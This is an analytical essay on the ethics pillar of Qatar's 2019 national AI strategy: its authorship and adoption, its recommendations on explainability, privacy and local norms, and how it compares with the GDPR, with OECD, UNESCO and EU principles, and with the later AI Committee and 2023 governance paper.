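# The ethics and public policy pillar of Qatar's AI strategy Blueprint

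## How the Blueprint was written and adopted, 2018 to 2019

"Ethics and public policy" is the sixth and last pillar of Qatar's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence, a research group in Doha, published the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Qatar* in February 2019 as a blueprint for the government to consider. The government adopted the Blueprint that October. The pillar fills one page of the short document, with three paragraphs on the problems AI raises and four recommendations on explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy, creating a national framework for AI ethics, and keeping that framework consistent with Qatari norms and international guidelines.

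Qatar has not retired the Blueprint's ethics pillar, set out on page 15, although it dates from early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Strategies, Policies and Guidelines* page offers the 2019 strategy alongside two newer documents on ethical AI, and the ministry's *About the AI Committee* lists carrying out the strategy among the committee's duties. In 2026, the International Media Office, the government's press office, still presented the six pillars, including ethics, as the national strategy on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. Anyone who wants to know what Qatar has officially endorsed on AI ethics therefore has to start with page 15.

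### The institute and its director

Ahmed Elmagarmid, a database researcher who taught at Purdue University in Indiana for 22 years, is the person most closely associated with the strategy. The Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's *Prof. Ahmed Elmagarmid* page lists his expertise as database technology, data integration and data quality, which roughly means combining records from many sources and dealing with the errors in them. *Ahmed Elmagarmid*, a profile by the Qatar Foundation education initiative WISE, credits him with six books and over 180 papers. His background is in neither ethics nor law, but data quality bears on one worry in the ethics pillar, that a system trained on skewed data will give skewed results.

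Elmagarmid founded the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in 2010 and has run it ever since, according to *Dr. Ahmed Elmagarmid*, a Hamad Bin Khalifa University staff biography that still listed him as executive director in August 2026. He may not hold the post much longer, since the university's *Executive Director*, a job advertisement closing on 22 September 2026, invites applications from people who can start in March 2027.

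QCRI is a national research institute that operates under Hamad Bin Khalifa University. Its founder, the Qatar Foundation, is a private non-profit organisation that supports the country's move away from an oil and gas economy. The Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence (QCAI), which issued the Blueprint, is part of QCRI and began as a common label for the institute's existing machine-learning projects.

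From the start the centre had a policy role as well as a scientific one. In the 2018 announcement, Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *HBKU's QCRI to Launch Center for Artificial Intelligence*, the university promised that the centre would write guidelines to help people in Qatar use AI in keeping with local cultural norms. So the local half of the ethics pillar's "local and international" formula predates the Blueprint. (The policy role has since faded from view: Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *Qatar Center for Artificial intelligence*, a more recent description, is about algorithms, precision medicine and AI for social good, with no mention of guidelines.)

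The launch event was a lecture on 9 September 2018 by Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford and a member of QCRI's scientific advisory committee. A few weeks later, in *Impetus for QCAI*, Elmagarmid (2018) wrote that he wanted the centre to serve QCRI's own projects, bring together scattered national efforts, develop a "national strategy for AI", and help the country and the region keep pace with the new technology. He named food security, transport, healthcare and cybersecurity as areas of urgent need and described an intensifying "AI race" among nations, but did not mention ethics.

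Before the centre opened, Hamad Bin Khalifa University published an unsigned text about it that raised ethical questions. The writer asked whether it is ethical to let a machine decide who receives a scarce organ transplant, who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone, and where governments should draw the line between the benefits of AI and privacy. These were practical concerns in Doha. The writer saw a "data attack" on Qatar's information systems as the trigger for the blockade of June 2017, when four Arab states cut ties with the country. The transplant example reappears on the Blueprint's ethics page, and other passages, including one about Internet use in Qatar, appear elsewhere in the Blueprint almost word for word. This strongly suggests that QCRI's staff were already drafting the strategy, including its ethical questions, by the middle of 2018.

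### From proposal to national strategy

QCAI released the Blueprint on 7 February 2019. Chauhan (2019), in *QCAI releases National AI Strategy for Qatar*, described it as a document to "inform and advise" the country's leadership, and as a blueprint for a *potential* national strategy. The case for a strategy was largely economic. Chauhan wrote that many countries had published AI strategies in the previous two years, and that countries that lost the race might become less prosperous.

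The Blueprint was still a proposal that summer. In TechTalks' *How Qatar plans to become a global leader in artificial intelligence* (2019), published in July, three of QCRI's research directors, Sanjay Chawla, Ashraf Aboulnaga and Stephan Vogel, explained the thinking behind it, and the centre hoped that the government would adopt it "or a variation of it". The same article has the fullest discussion of law from this period, by Georgios Dimitropoulos of the university's College of Law. He argued that the state should both constrain AI and enable it. It would constrain AI mainly through data protection, building on a law Qatar had passed in 2016. But constraint alone would probably hold back innovation, so the state also had to encourage the technology, for instance with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. Dimitropoulos also said that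 AI would make it easier for a government to regulate its citizens' behaviour, and that many of them would dislike being monitored. An ethics framework would not remove this problem.

At QITCOM, a large technology conference in Doha, Jassim bin Saif Al Sulaiti, then Minister of Transport and Communications, announced that Qatar had adopted the strategy. QCAI dates the announcement to 29 October 2019, while *Qatar plots its AI future* (Araz, 2020), an analysis for the Middle East Institute in Washington, gives 30 October. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because *Qatar's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy launched at QITCOM* (Kumar, 2019) reported on the morning of the 30th that the minister had spoken "yesterday".

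Kumar's long account of the speech includes the minister's remarks on smart cities, 5G networks, cybercrime and the hacking that preceded the blockade, but nothing on AI ethics.

The Blueprint names no authors, so it is harder to establish who wrote it. The minister said "we have developed" the strategy, in collaboration with QCRI and "some renowned experts from international universities", whom he did not name. Hamad Bin Khalifa University (2019) quoted him in its own statement, but said that QCRI had produced a blueprint and the country had accepted it. The order of events favours the university's version, since QCAI had published the text eight months earlier and in July was still hoping for its adoption. The adopted document also reads as advice from outside the government. It is full of things that Qatar "should" do, and its conclusion still refers to "the proposed strategy".

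The summaries suggest that the Blueprint was changed before it was adopted. In February Chauhan listed a government task force on employment among the key recommendations, but the adopted employment pillar does not include one. The fifth pillar's title also changed slightly after July. The central idea of the ethics pillar, a framework rooted in local context and aligned with international norms, is the same in Chauhan's February summary, in the July article and in the adopted text.

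Fairly little can be attributed to Elmagarmid personally. He led the institute, and in 2018 he publicly gave QCAI the task of developing a national strategy. Another profile of him, by WISE, describes QCRI as developing the strategy "under his guidance", the closest any source comes to calling it his. At the adoption, he told Gulf Times (2019) that it was an honour for QCRI to see "our blueprint" launched as the national strategy, and that Qatar could "lead by example" in embracing a future in which AI touches almost every important activity. Neither remark is about ethics, so it would be wrong to quote the ethics page as his own words. He and four others later wrote *An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region* (Aboulnaga, Chawla and colleagues, 2021), which restates the pillars for an international readership of computer scientists and briefly discusses ethics.

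### Six pillars and two roles

The Blueprint's six pillars, under the titles they have in the adopted text, are these:

1. *Race for Talent in the "AI+X" Era*. Schools and universities should teach AI across all disciplines, and Qatar should draw specialists from abroad with good incentives and fast residency permits. ("AI+X" is shorthand for AI combined with any other field, such as medicine.)
2. *Data Access is Paramount*. Organisations should share more data, within the limits of Qatar's privacy law, and Qatar should lead diplomatic efforts for data-sharing among countries with small populations.
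3. *The Changing Landscape of Employment*. The government should pay businesses to adopt AI instead of relying on cheap labour, and should train citizens to manage, build and invest in AI.
4. *New Business and Economic Opportunities*. Qatar should build the computing infrastructure and the stable regulation that would attract AI companies from around the world.
5. *Qatar – AI + X Focus Areas*. Qatar should develop its own systems where it has an advantage or a strategic need, as in Arabic language processing, national security, medicine, transport, food security, and oil and gas.
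6. *Ethics and public policy*. The government should write guidelines and a governance framework for AI, which will matter more as the technology enters policing, courts, health and warfare.

The pillars' titles vary between sources. The sixth is "Ethics and Governance of AI" in the Blueprint's executive summary but "Thought Leadership in AI Ethics" in the announcements of February and October 2019. The second title makes ethics sound like a matter of reputation, another field in which Qatar might excel.

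The pillars reflect two roles that QCAI wanted Qatar to play. It would be a producer, able to make world-class AI applications in areas of national interest, and an "efficient consumer" of AI, with an educated citizenry, sound laws and ethical guidelines. Ethics belongs to the consumer role, as part of what a country needs in order to use AI well, including AI built by others. The sixth pillar therefore matters more than its length suggests, because Qatar was always going to buy most of its AI. Aboulnaga and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the country would remain a net importer of the technology for the foreseeable future.

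### How much of the Blueprint is about ethics

Ethics takes up one of the eight pages that the Blueprint devotes to its six pillars. The pages before the pillars have headings such as "The Global AI Race" and "Why Qatar Should Participate in the AI Race". QCAI identified two threats to Qatar in an AI future, both economic. If the country does not compete in AI, its plans to diversify away from fossil fuels will suffer, and automation may take over the office work that most employed Qataris do. (In 2016, 23% of Qatari men in the workforce and 28% of Qatari women had clerical jobs.) The list does not include biased decisions or intrusive monitoring. The conclusion, a page about urgency and competitive advantage, does not mention ethics.

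The Blueprint raises some ethical concerns in its other pillars. It acknowledges under the data pillar that sharing data can violate people's privacy, and it proposes under the talent pillar that children learn to reject an AI system's recommendation when it plainly conflicts with common sense. But it also proposes, in its pages on focus areas, analysing social-media traffic for national security and building medical research on the genome data of Qatari citizens, and those pages don't mention consent.

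Outside readers saw the Blueprint as economic policy. Oxford Business Group's *Leading role* described the Blueprint's purpose as identifying economic opportunities and research potential, and mentioned ethics only when listing its pillars. Araz also saw a bid for competitiveness, but credited the ethics page with foresight because it named the areas where AI was most open to abuse before problems arose. He thought setting norms could itself serve Qatar's commercial aims by building trust among trading partners.

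The ethics pillar mainly calls for a longer document to be written, and one page can be enough for that if somebody follows it up. The last ethics recommendation is more telling than the page count. It requires the framework to fit local norms and international guidance, and also to help make Qatar "a leading proponent of AI", so even the ethics page includes the goal of competing in AI.

### The terms the ethics page relies on

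Most of the AI that QCAI had in mind is machine learning, in which a system learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. To build a system that detects lung cancer, engineers collect many lung scans that doctors have already marked as showing cancer or not. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the system until its answers mostly match the doctors', and the system can judge new scans. Vogel told TechTalks, "If you don't have the data, there is no AI." He added that an algorithm for detecting lung cancer could not play chess, which was a fair description of the field in 2019, before general-purpose language models.

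This way of building software causes the "black box" problem. A large model may contain millions or billions of adjusted numbers, and an engineer can inspect every one of them and still not find out why the system turned down a particular loan application. Explainability is the degree to which someone can state the reasons for a system's output in terms a person understands. QCAI says the output should be "describable in plain natural language".

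A system that learns from examples also learns their flaws. If a company has mostly hired men, a system trained on its past decisions may prefer men, though nobody intended it. Deleting a sensitive detail, such as race, from the data does not necessarily help, because other details, such as an address, can indicate it. Aboulnaga and colleagues cited American models for deciding the length of jail sentences, which amplified racial bias even though they received no information about race.

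Soft law is published guidance that organisations are asked, but not legally obliged, to follow. Qatar's 2016 privacy statute, by contrast, is binding law. The Blueprint leans towards soft law. In its data pillar, QCAI proposed data-sharing guidelines for everyone and suggested that the government could make them mandatory for its own bodies. The ethics pillar includes no such suggestion for the explainability guidelines it recommends.

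## What the ethics pillar proposes and what it leaves out

The ethics page opens with QCAI's warning that AI methods tend to become black boxes and sometimes do not fit the principles of fairness, accountability and transparency. QCAI added that algorithms inherit the biases in their data, so Qatar needs mechanisms to guarantee outputs "consistent with societal norms".

A system can match a society's norms and still be biased. For example, a hiring system might learn from a company's past decisions to prefer men. If people in that society think of the job as men's work, the system's output matches the norm that caused its bias. QCAI did not say whether such a system would be acceptable.

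*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compares the AI strategies of the six Gulf Cooperation Council countries and lists the ethical principles in each. It does not list Qatar under transparency or fairness, though QCAI named both in the ethics pillar.

### Explainability and the transplant example

The first recommendation is for the government to issue guidelines on how much explainability "different types of decisions" require. Varying the requirement makes sense, because a patient who loses a place in the queue for a liver needs reasons in a way that few people do for a film suggestion. But QCAI did not list any types of decision or levels of explanation, or say whether the explanation should go to the patient, the doctor, an inspector or someone else.

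The pillar's one worked example is an algorithm that decides which patients get priority for scarce organs. QCAI warned that a "pure data" solution might inadvertently use longevity as a criterion and rank patients mostly by age. It did not explain how, but this could happen if a hospital trained a system on past transplants to predict how many years of life each patient would gain from a new organ. The system might predict 35 years for a patient aged 30 and 12 years for a patient aged 65 (these numbers are invented). If the hospital ranked patients by that prediction, the young would mostly come first, even though nobody told the system to favour them. Deleting patients' ages might not change the ranking much, since medical records contain many other signs of age.

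A good explanation would show the hospital that the older patient ranks lower because he or she is predicted to gain fewer years of life, and that age accounts for most of the difference, but not whether this is fair. One doctor might think that a 30-year-old has the stronger claim, having had less of a life. Another might think that the sickest patient should always go first. They can agree about how the algorithm works and still disagree about whether to use it.

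Britain has had the reverse problem. In 2018 it began matching donated livers to patients nationally, using a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as more years of life gained and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The score is a patient's predicted survival with the liver minus predicted survival without it. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain why it disadvantaged younger patients when it ought to have favoured them. The developers counted survival only over the first five years because longer-term data were not readily available. Over five years, most groups of patients do about equally well with a new liver, so the score depends almost entirely on how long they would live without one. Younger patients tend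 to survive longer without a transplant, so they score lower. One liver specialist said patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

The British case suggests that explainability alone may not ensure fairness. The scheme uses regression models, which are among the easier kinds to inspect, and a patient group pointed out the effect of the five-year cap in 2015, three years before the launch, but the developers kept it. Narayanan and colleagues argue that people tend to look for unfairness in a model's inputs, although the choice of what to predict often matters more. A useful Qatari guideline would therefore have to make organisations disclose what their systems predict, over what period, and from what data.

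Follow-up studies also support the scheme, finding that it saves more lives than the system it replaced. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes that earlier system, in which livers went to transplant centres by region and then to patients by need. Britain therefore moved from allocating by need to allocating by benefit, both defensible standards, and got an age effect that neither standard required. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from SCR*, a paper for the scheme's advisory group, indicates that in late 2025 statisticians were still helping to evaluate changes arising from a formal review.

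### Privacy: why look to Europe?

QCAI's privacy concerns were mainly about companies. It wrote that for many technology firms the user is the product and advertisers are the customers. It proposed that Qatar use the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, as a template for guidelines to protect citizens from "online exploitation". The recommendation itself is vaguer and does not mention the GDPR. In it, QCAI tells the government to build on privacy and data-sharing guidelines that the ministry and its predecessor, ictQatar, had already issued.

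Qatar also had its own privacy law by then. The Emir issued *Law No. (13) of 2016 on Protecting Personal Data Privacy* in November 2016, and DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Qatar* describes it as the first general data protection law in any Gulf Cooperation Council country. QCAI cited the law under the data pillar but did not mention it on the ethics page or explain there why Qatar should look to Europe instead.

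The most likely reason is that the Qatari law was already dated. It was still fairly new in 2019, but according to DataGuidance, a legal information service, it is broadly modelled on the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR had replaced by then. The law also has no article on decisions made by machines, an obvious gap for anyone writing an AI strategy.

| | Qatar's 2016 law | The GDPR |
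|---|---|---|
| Consent | Needed, unless processing is necessary for a "lawful purpose" | One of six legal grounds for processing |
| Individual rights | Access, correction, erasure, objection, withdrawal of consent | The same, plus the right to take one's data to another provider |
| Automated decisions | No article | A right to refuse significant decisions made solely by machine, with exceptions |
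| Largest fines | 5 million riyals (about $1.4 million) | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Complaints | To a government department, then to the minister | To an independent regulator, then to the courts |

The two laws are closest on individual rights, but the details differ. Article 5 of the Qatari law lets people object to processing that is unnecessary, excessive, discriminatory, unfair or illegal. The GDPR's section on the *Right to object and automated individual decision-making* puts more of the burden on the organisation. It lets a person object to many kinds of processing on grounds relating to their own situation, and the organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

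Qatar's consent requirement is weaker than it first appears because it has a broad exception for a "lawful purpose". Qatar defines this term almost circularly, as the purpose for which someone processes the data "in accordance with the law". But the Qatari law is arguably the stricter of the two on sensitive data, because anyone who wants to process data about health, ethnic origin, religion, children, marriage or crime needs permission from a government department first.

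For AI, the biggest difference is Article 22 of the GDPR. The article, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, lets people refuse to have a machine alone make a decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then organisations need safeguards, which may include the right to have a human step in, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* notes. A patient whom an algorithm had ranked last for a liver might well want that right. However, a hospital could probably avoid the article by having a doctor genuinely decide each case.

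Enforcement was the other weak point. In Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), lawyers at GLA & Company call the Qatari law less stringent than the GDPR. They note that it has no procedure for group complaints and does not explicitly apply to companies abroad. The second gap matters because many of the advertising-funded companies QCAI had in mind are foreign.

Public enforcement came late. The earliest ruling listed in Baker McKenzie's *Qatar*, an enforcement update by the law firm, dates from December 2024, eight years after the law. The regulator ordered a technology company to improve its data protection after a customer complained, and issued similar orders to an online retailer and a building contractor in the following months. The Peninsula's *National Cyber Security Agency issues binding decision against sports company* (2026) reported another order that February. None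 of these reports mentions a fine. (The lawyers writing for Chambers said in March 2026 that there had been no widely reported enforcement in the previous two years, which is hard to square with these decisions.)

QCAI's proposal also had a weakness, because it would have used the GDPR as a template for *guidelines* and so borrowed the content of a binding law without its fines. Something like this has since happened. DLA Piper notes that the regulator's guidelines bring in European concepts and cover matters that the Qatari law does not. By April 2026 they included human review of automated decisions when a person objects, according to The Peninsula's *NCSA issues guidelines on individual's Personal Data Privacy Protection Law in Qatar* (2026). The statute still contains no such duty, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

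### A framework for policing, courts, health and warfare

The third and most ambitious recommendation is that Qatar develop an "AI Ethics and Governance" framework, because ethical questions will matter more as AI spreads into "sensitive areas of society such as policing, courts, health, and warfare".

QCAI called these four areas sensitive and listed them to explain why Qatar would need a framework. Araz wrote that the Blueprint identifies them as "especially ripe for abuse", which is stronger than QCAI's wording. QCAI proposed no rule for any of the areas, such as whether a court may use software to help decide a sentence or whether a weapon may select its own targets.

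A framework would have mattered most in policing and warfare, because data law offers the least protection there. Article 18 of the 2016 law lets a government authority process personal data without consent or notice in order to protect national security, foreign relations or the state's economic interests, or to prevent and investigate crime. The authority must keep a special record of the data, but the article does not provide for anyone outside the authority to check it.

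### Local norms and the Moral Machine

The final recommendation is that the framework "must be consistent" with Qatari "social, cultural, and religious norms" as well as with international guidelines. QCAI gives its evidence for following local norms in footnote 17. There it first recommends two foreign sources, a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute in New York and the European Commission's draft ethics guidelines. It then says that many ethical issues in AI "have to be studied in the context of local cultural norms", and cites a paper in *Nature* on how people's moral judgments vary.

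The paper is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which reports on an online game about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. The player sees two outcomes, such as three elderly pedestrians dying or three passengers dying, and clicks on the preferable one. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The game ran in ten languages, including Arabic, and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

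Players' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. On age, the probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones. Awad and colleagues then took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, scored each on the nine preferences, and grouped the countries with similar scores. They found three clusters:

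- a Western cluster, with North America and many European countries;
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

The clusters differed mainly in how much weight people gave to each factor. The preference for the young, for instance, was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. This difference is relevant to the transplant example, where the question is how much age should count, but QCAI did not make the connection.

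Note 17 is correct that moral judgments in the study varied between cultures. QCAI also wrote of "significant" demographic variation, but the researchers found that age, sex, income, education, politics and religion each had only small effects, and none reversed any of the nine preferences.

The bigger problem is that the recommendation does not follow from the study. The fact that people in different countries judge differently does not mean that each country's rules should match its people's judgments. The same study gives good reasons to doubt that they should. In countries with more economic inequality, players were more inclined to save high-status characters over low-status ones. In countries where women have worse prospects for health and survival, players had a weaker preference for saving women. If local opinion were enough to justify a rule, a very unequal country would be right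 to program its cars to protect executives ahead of homeless people. Hardly anyone would accept that, and QCAI's warning about biased data suggests that QCAI would not have accepted it either.

A better argument for local norms is that people will not use or tolerate technology whose rules they find repugnant. Awad and colleagues make this argument and conclude that policymakers should at least know what the public thinks, but they also write that public preferences should not necessarily be the "primary arbiter" of policy. They also warn that their players chose to take part and may not represent their countries. This supports the footnote's call to study local norms, but not the recommendation's much stronger "must be consistent".

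### Whose norms, and who decides?

The term "Qatari norms" is also ambiguous. By QCAI's figures, about 10% of Qatar's 2.5 million residents are Qatari. A Moral Machine sample from Qatar would be based on where players live, so it could consist mostly of foreigners. The page does not specify whether the norms of the other 90% count, although police systems and hospital algorithms would apply to them too.

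The ethics pillar also does not mention Islam by name, though the Blueprint's talent pillar does, in a remark about medieval Islamic philosophy. Albous and colleagues suggest that the Islamic emphasis on privacy could inform rules about data, that the principle of social justice could inform rules about fairness, and that facial recognition might clash with traditional values of modesty. But they point out that interpretations of Islamic principles differ across the Gulf, so somebody has to choose between them.

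QCAI didn't say who would do this work, which a computing institute or a ministry could not easily do alone. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of how well language models know Islamic law, includes a survey of religious authorities who hold that rulings must stay with qualified human scholars. Public opinion surveys of the kind published in *Nature* would not satisfy them. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) proposes that Islamic scholarly bodies set up standing technical committees with regular access to machine-learning researchers and neurologists. The Blueprint does not include any such arrangement.

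The page also does not cover what happens when local norms and foreign guidelines conflict. They could easily conflict over age. Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving prohibit choosing between victims by personal features such as age, while Moral Machine players strongly preferred to save the young. If a country's public shared that preference, no rule could satisfy both local norms and a guideline like Germany's, and someone would have to decide which to follow.

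### The missing parts and the other pillars

The ethics pillar's practical omissions include an oversight body, penalties, a budget, a deadline and a procedure for people harmed by AI systems. It names fairness as a principle but doesn't define it, so the principle can't be used to settle even the pillar's own transplant example. The pillar also omits liability, though QCAI's colleagues were thinking about it. In TechTalks, Dimitropoulos and Chawla put accountability first among the issues they expected AI to raise.

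The Blueprint does propose one new public body, a "data strategy office", but it belongs to the data pillar. The office would teach government and business to use data as "a strategic resource" and write guidelines for sharing it. This pillar pulls in a different direction from the ethics page. QCAI wanted "broad access to and sharing of data", praised China for using data as a strategic tool, and described privacy as one of two obstacles to sharing, though it called people's worries justified. It did require data sharing to be consistent with Qatar's privacy law and wanted to spell out the duties of whoever receives the data, so the two pillars are compatible on paper. (TechTalks summarised the data pillar as calling for rules that "respect cultural norms", a condition that isn't in the adopted text.)

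The conflict with the focus-area pillar is harder to dismiss. There, QCAI suggested analysing social-media traffic for security and said medical researchers could draw on wearable devices, health records and "even social media". The ethics page addresses exploitation by companies but sets no limits on monitoring by the state. The 2016 law doesn't fill this gap because it has a security exemption. It also exempts public-interest research from the consent requirement, although researchers would still need a permit for health data.

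The best defence of the page is that a strategy sets a direction and leaves the rules to later documents. This is fair and answers many of the complaints above. It would be unreasonable to expect a one-page text to define fairness or set the size of fines, and a detailed rulebook from February 2019 would have become outdated. Albous and colleagues also found a similar reliance on soft law across the Gulf, so Qatar was not unusual in its region.

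But the defence only works if someone is responsible for writing the later documents. QCAI proposed an office to do this for data, but for ethics it wrote that "Qatar" should develop a framework, without naming a body to do it.

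## International principles and the 2023 governance paper, 2019 to 2023

When QCAI wrote in February 2019 that Qatar's framework must be consistent with international guidelines, governments had not yet agreed on any. Three prominent sets appeared in the next three years, from an expert group set up by the European Commission; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries; and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. All three are voluntary. They are broader than the ethics pillar and contain answers to a few questions that QCAI left open.

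### What the international principles ask for

The European group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented its final text on 8 April 2019. QCAI cited the draft in the Blueprint, and the citation was still there when the government adopted the Blueprint six months after the final text came out. This was a small missed opportunity, because the ethics page does not cover how to reconcile conflicting ethical requirements, and the final version has more on that subject, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

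The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the group's seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. In July 2020 the group turned them into a checklist developers can use to assess their own systems.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in May 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights (including fairness and privacy), transparency, safety, and accountability. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024, partly because of generative AI. Under the current text, for instance, people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. In five further recommendations, the OECD advises governments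 to fund research, support data and computing infrastructure, test AI in controlled settings, train workers and cooperate abroad. Much of this resembles the rest of the Blueprint, so QCAI was not unusual in putting ethics alongside industrial policy.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted in November 2021, is the longest and most demanding of the three. It has four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including gender, culture and health. According to UNESCO, all 193 member states adopted it, including Qatar.

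The three documents are particularly useful on explainability, where QCAI left the details open. The European group wants explanations adapted to the people receiving them. The OECD wants people harmed by a system to get enough information to challenge its output. UNESCO comes closest to the rule QCAI was asking for. It says a meaningful explanation should come with any decision whose effect on a person is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. That would cover a patient's place in the queue for a liver, but not a film suggestion. UNESCO also says that, as a rule, AI systems should not make life-and-death decisions, so a doctor would have the final say on QCAI's transplant list.

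UNESCO's rule against using AI for mass surveillance is more difficult for Qatar, because QCAI's proposed analysis of social-media traffic could break it, depending on how much traffic the state collects and about whom.

The documents also help answer what should happen when local norms and international guidelines conflict. UNESCO asks for respect for cultural diversity, but within human rights law, under which a state may limit a right only if the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The OECD mostly avoids the problem. *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that the drafters preferred terms such as "fairness" to "ethics" because ethics varies between cultures. QCAI made the same observation but responded by making local norms a requirement.

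### The ethics pillar against eight common themes

Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles and in 2020 identified eight recurring themes. One of these, "professional responsibility", covers the duties of the people who build and deploy AI, such as designing it carefully and consulting those it will affect. The table uses the OECD text as revised in 2024.

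| Theme | Ethics pillar | European Commission | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Recommended | Separate requirement | Part of human rights | Separate principle |
| Accountability | Only mentioned | Separate requirement | Separate principle | Separate principle |
| Safety and security | Absent | Separate requirement | Separate principle | Separate principle |
| Transparency and explainability | Recommended | Separate requirement | Separate principle | Separate principle |
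| Fairness and non-discrimination | Only mentioned | Separate requirement | Part of human rights | Separate principle |
| Human control | Absent | Separate requirement | Part of human rights and safety | Separate principle |
| Professional responsibility | Absent | In part: involving stakeholders | In part: responsible business conduct | In part: audits and impact assessments |
| Human values | Recommended, as Qatari norms | Social and environmental well-being | Well-being and human rights | Four founding values |

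The last row is the hardest to mark because, although QCAI recommended that the framework follow Qatari norms, one society's norms are not the same as values that all people are supposed to share.

Length and timing only partly explain the missing themes. The page is many times shorter than the documents compared with it, most of which did not exist yet, but the European draft that QCAI cited already covered both safety and human oversight. QCAI seems to have thought of AI mainly as software that gives advice or makes decisions about people, and asked whether its output was fair and understandable. It did not ask what would happen if the software failed or if nobody could stop it.

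### The AI Committee

The Artificial Intelligence Committee comes closest to being responsible for the ethics framework, but the government took more than three years after the strategy's adoption to get it working. Verdict dates the Cabinet's approval of a first draft decision to 3 March 2021. The Cabinet approved a draft again that summer, and Oxford Business Group's *Innovation catalyst* puts the committee's creation in September. The minister appointed the members in 2022. *The Artificial Intelligence Committee Holds Its First Meeting* (2022), from Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, is dated 20 November of that year, ten days before the release of ChatGPT.

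The ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* page describes a coordinating role with seven responsibilities: carrying out the strategy, overseeing the state's AI programmes, recommending training plans, proposing support for start-ups and research, building links with foreign institutions, attending conferences, and reporting on progress. None of the seven mentions ethics, although the page says elsewhere that the committee writes policies and guidelines to ensure ethical use. The page lists no power to investigate complaints, inspect systems or issue fines.

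The committee's membership also fits the economic pillars better than the ethical one. The ministry's *The Artificial Intelligence Committee* lists representatives of the ministries of interior, commerce and education, two universities, a science park, a research fund and a development bank. Of the four areas that QCAI called sensitive, only policing has an obvious representative, the interior ministry. The list includes no court, health ministry, armed forces or religious authority.

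Sources disagree about who leads the national AI committee. The ministry names Hassan Jassim Al Sayed, an adviser to the minister, as chairman. According to a biographical note in the 2023 governance paper, Elmagarmid "co-chairs the Qatar National AI committee". The Cabinet's first draft, as Gulf Times reported, gave the chair to the ministry and made a representative of QCRI vice-president, so "co-chairs" could be a loose description of the latter post. However, the ministry's list has no separate seat for QCRI, only one for its parent university.

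### How the 2023 paper compares foreign rules

QCRI returned to the subject in *A Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Qatar*. The paper has four named authors, including Chauhan, Elmagarmid and Sanjay Chawla, who leads QCAI. Readers can fairly treat it as a view Elmagarmid shares with his co-authors.

The 2023 governance paper raises many concerns that the ethics page left out, such as chatbots that confidently state falsehoods and the lack of safety guarantees for powerful models. It also gives "local context" a more practical meaning. According to the paper, almost no commercial AI system is trained on data representative of Qatar's population. A diagnostic tool trained mostly on patients of European ancestry could therefore miss illnesses in Doha. This is a better reason for local rules than the survey of moral opinions that QCAI cited in 2019, because it concerns whether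 the tool works.

The 2023 governance paper describes four ways of regulating AI. The European Union starts from individual rights and writes detailed law. The United States leaves companies free and intervenes issue by issue, though its government also steers the industry through research grants and procurement. Singapore uses a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework to ask companies to manage AI risks internally, decide how much human involvement each decision needs, reduce bias, and communicate clearly with users. Under China's "statist" approach, the state sets the goals and can change the rules quickly, without explicit consultation.

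Chauhan and colleagues leave China out of the detailed comparison because they think its statist approach does not suit a study of how countries frame rules. This is not very convincing, because by the middle of 2023 China had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, which was more AI-specific law than most countries had. They also credit China with pioneering the use of AI at industrial scale. They call Singapore and Qatar "quite similar" in size, objectives and governance system, but Singapore's elected parliament makes its laws, while in Qatar the Emir issues them.

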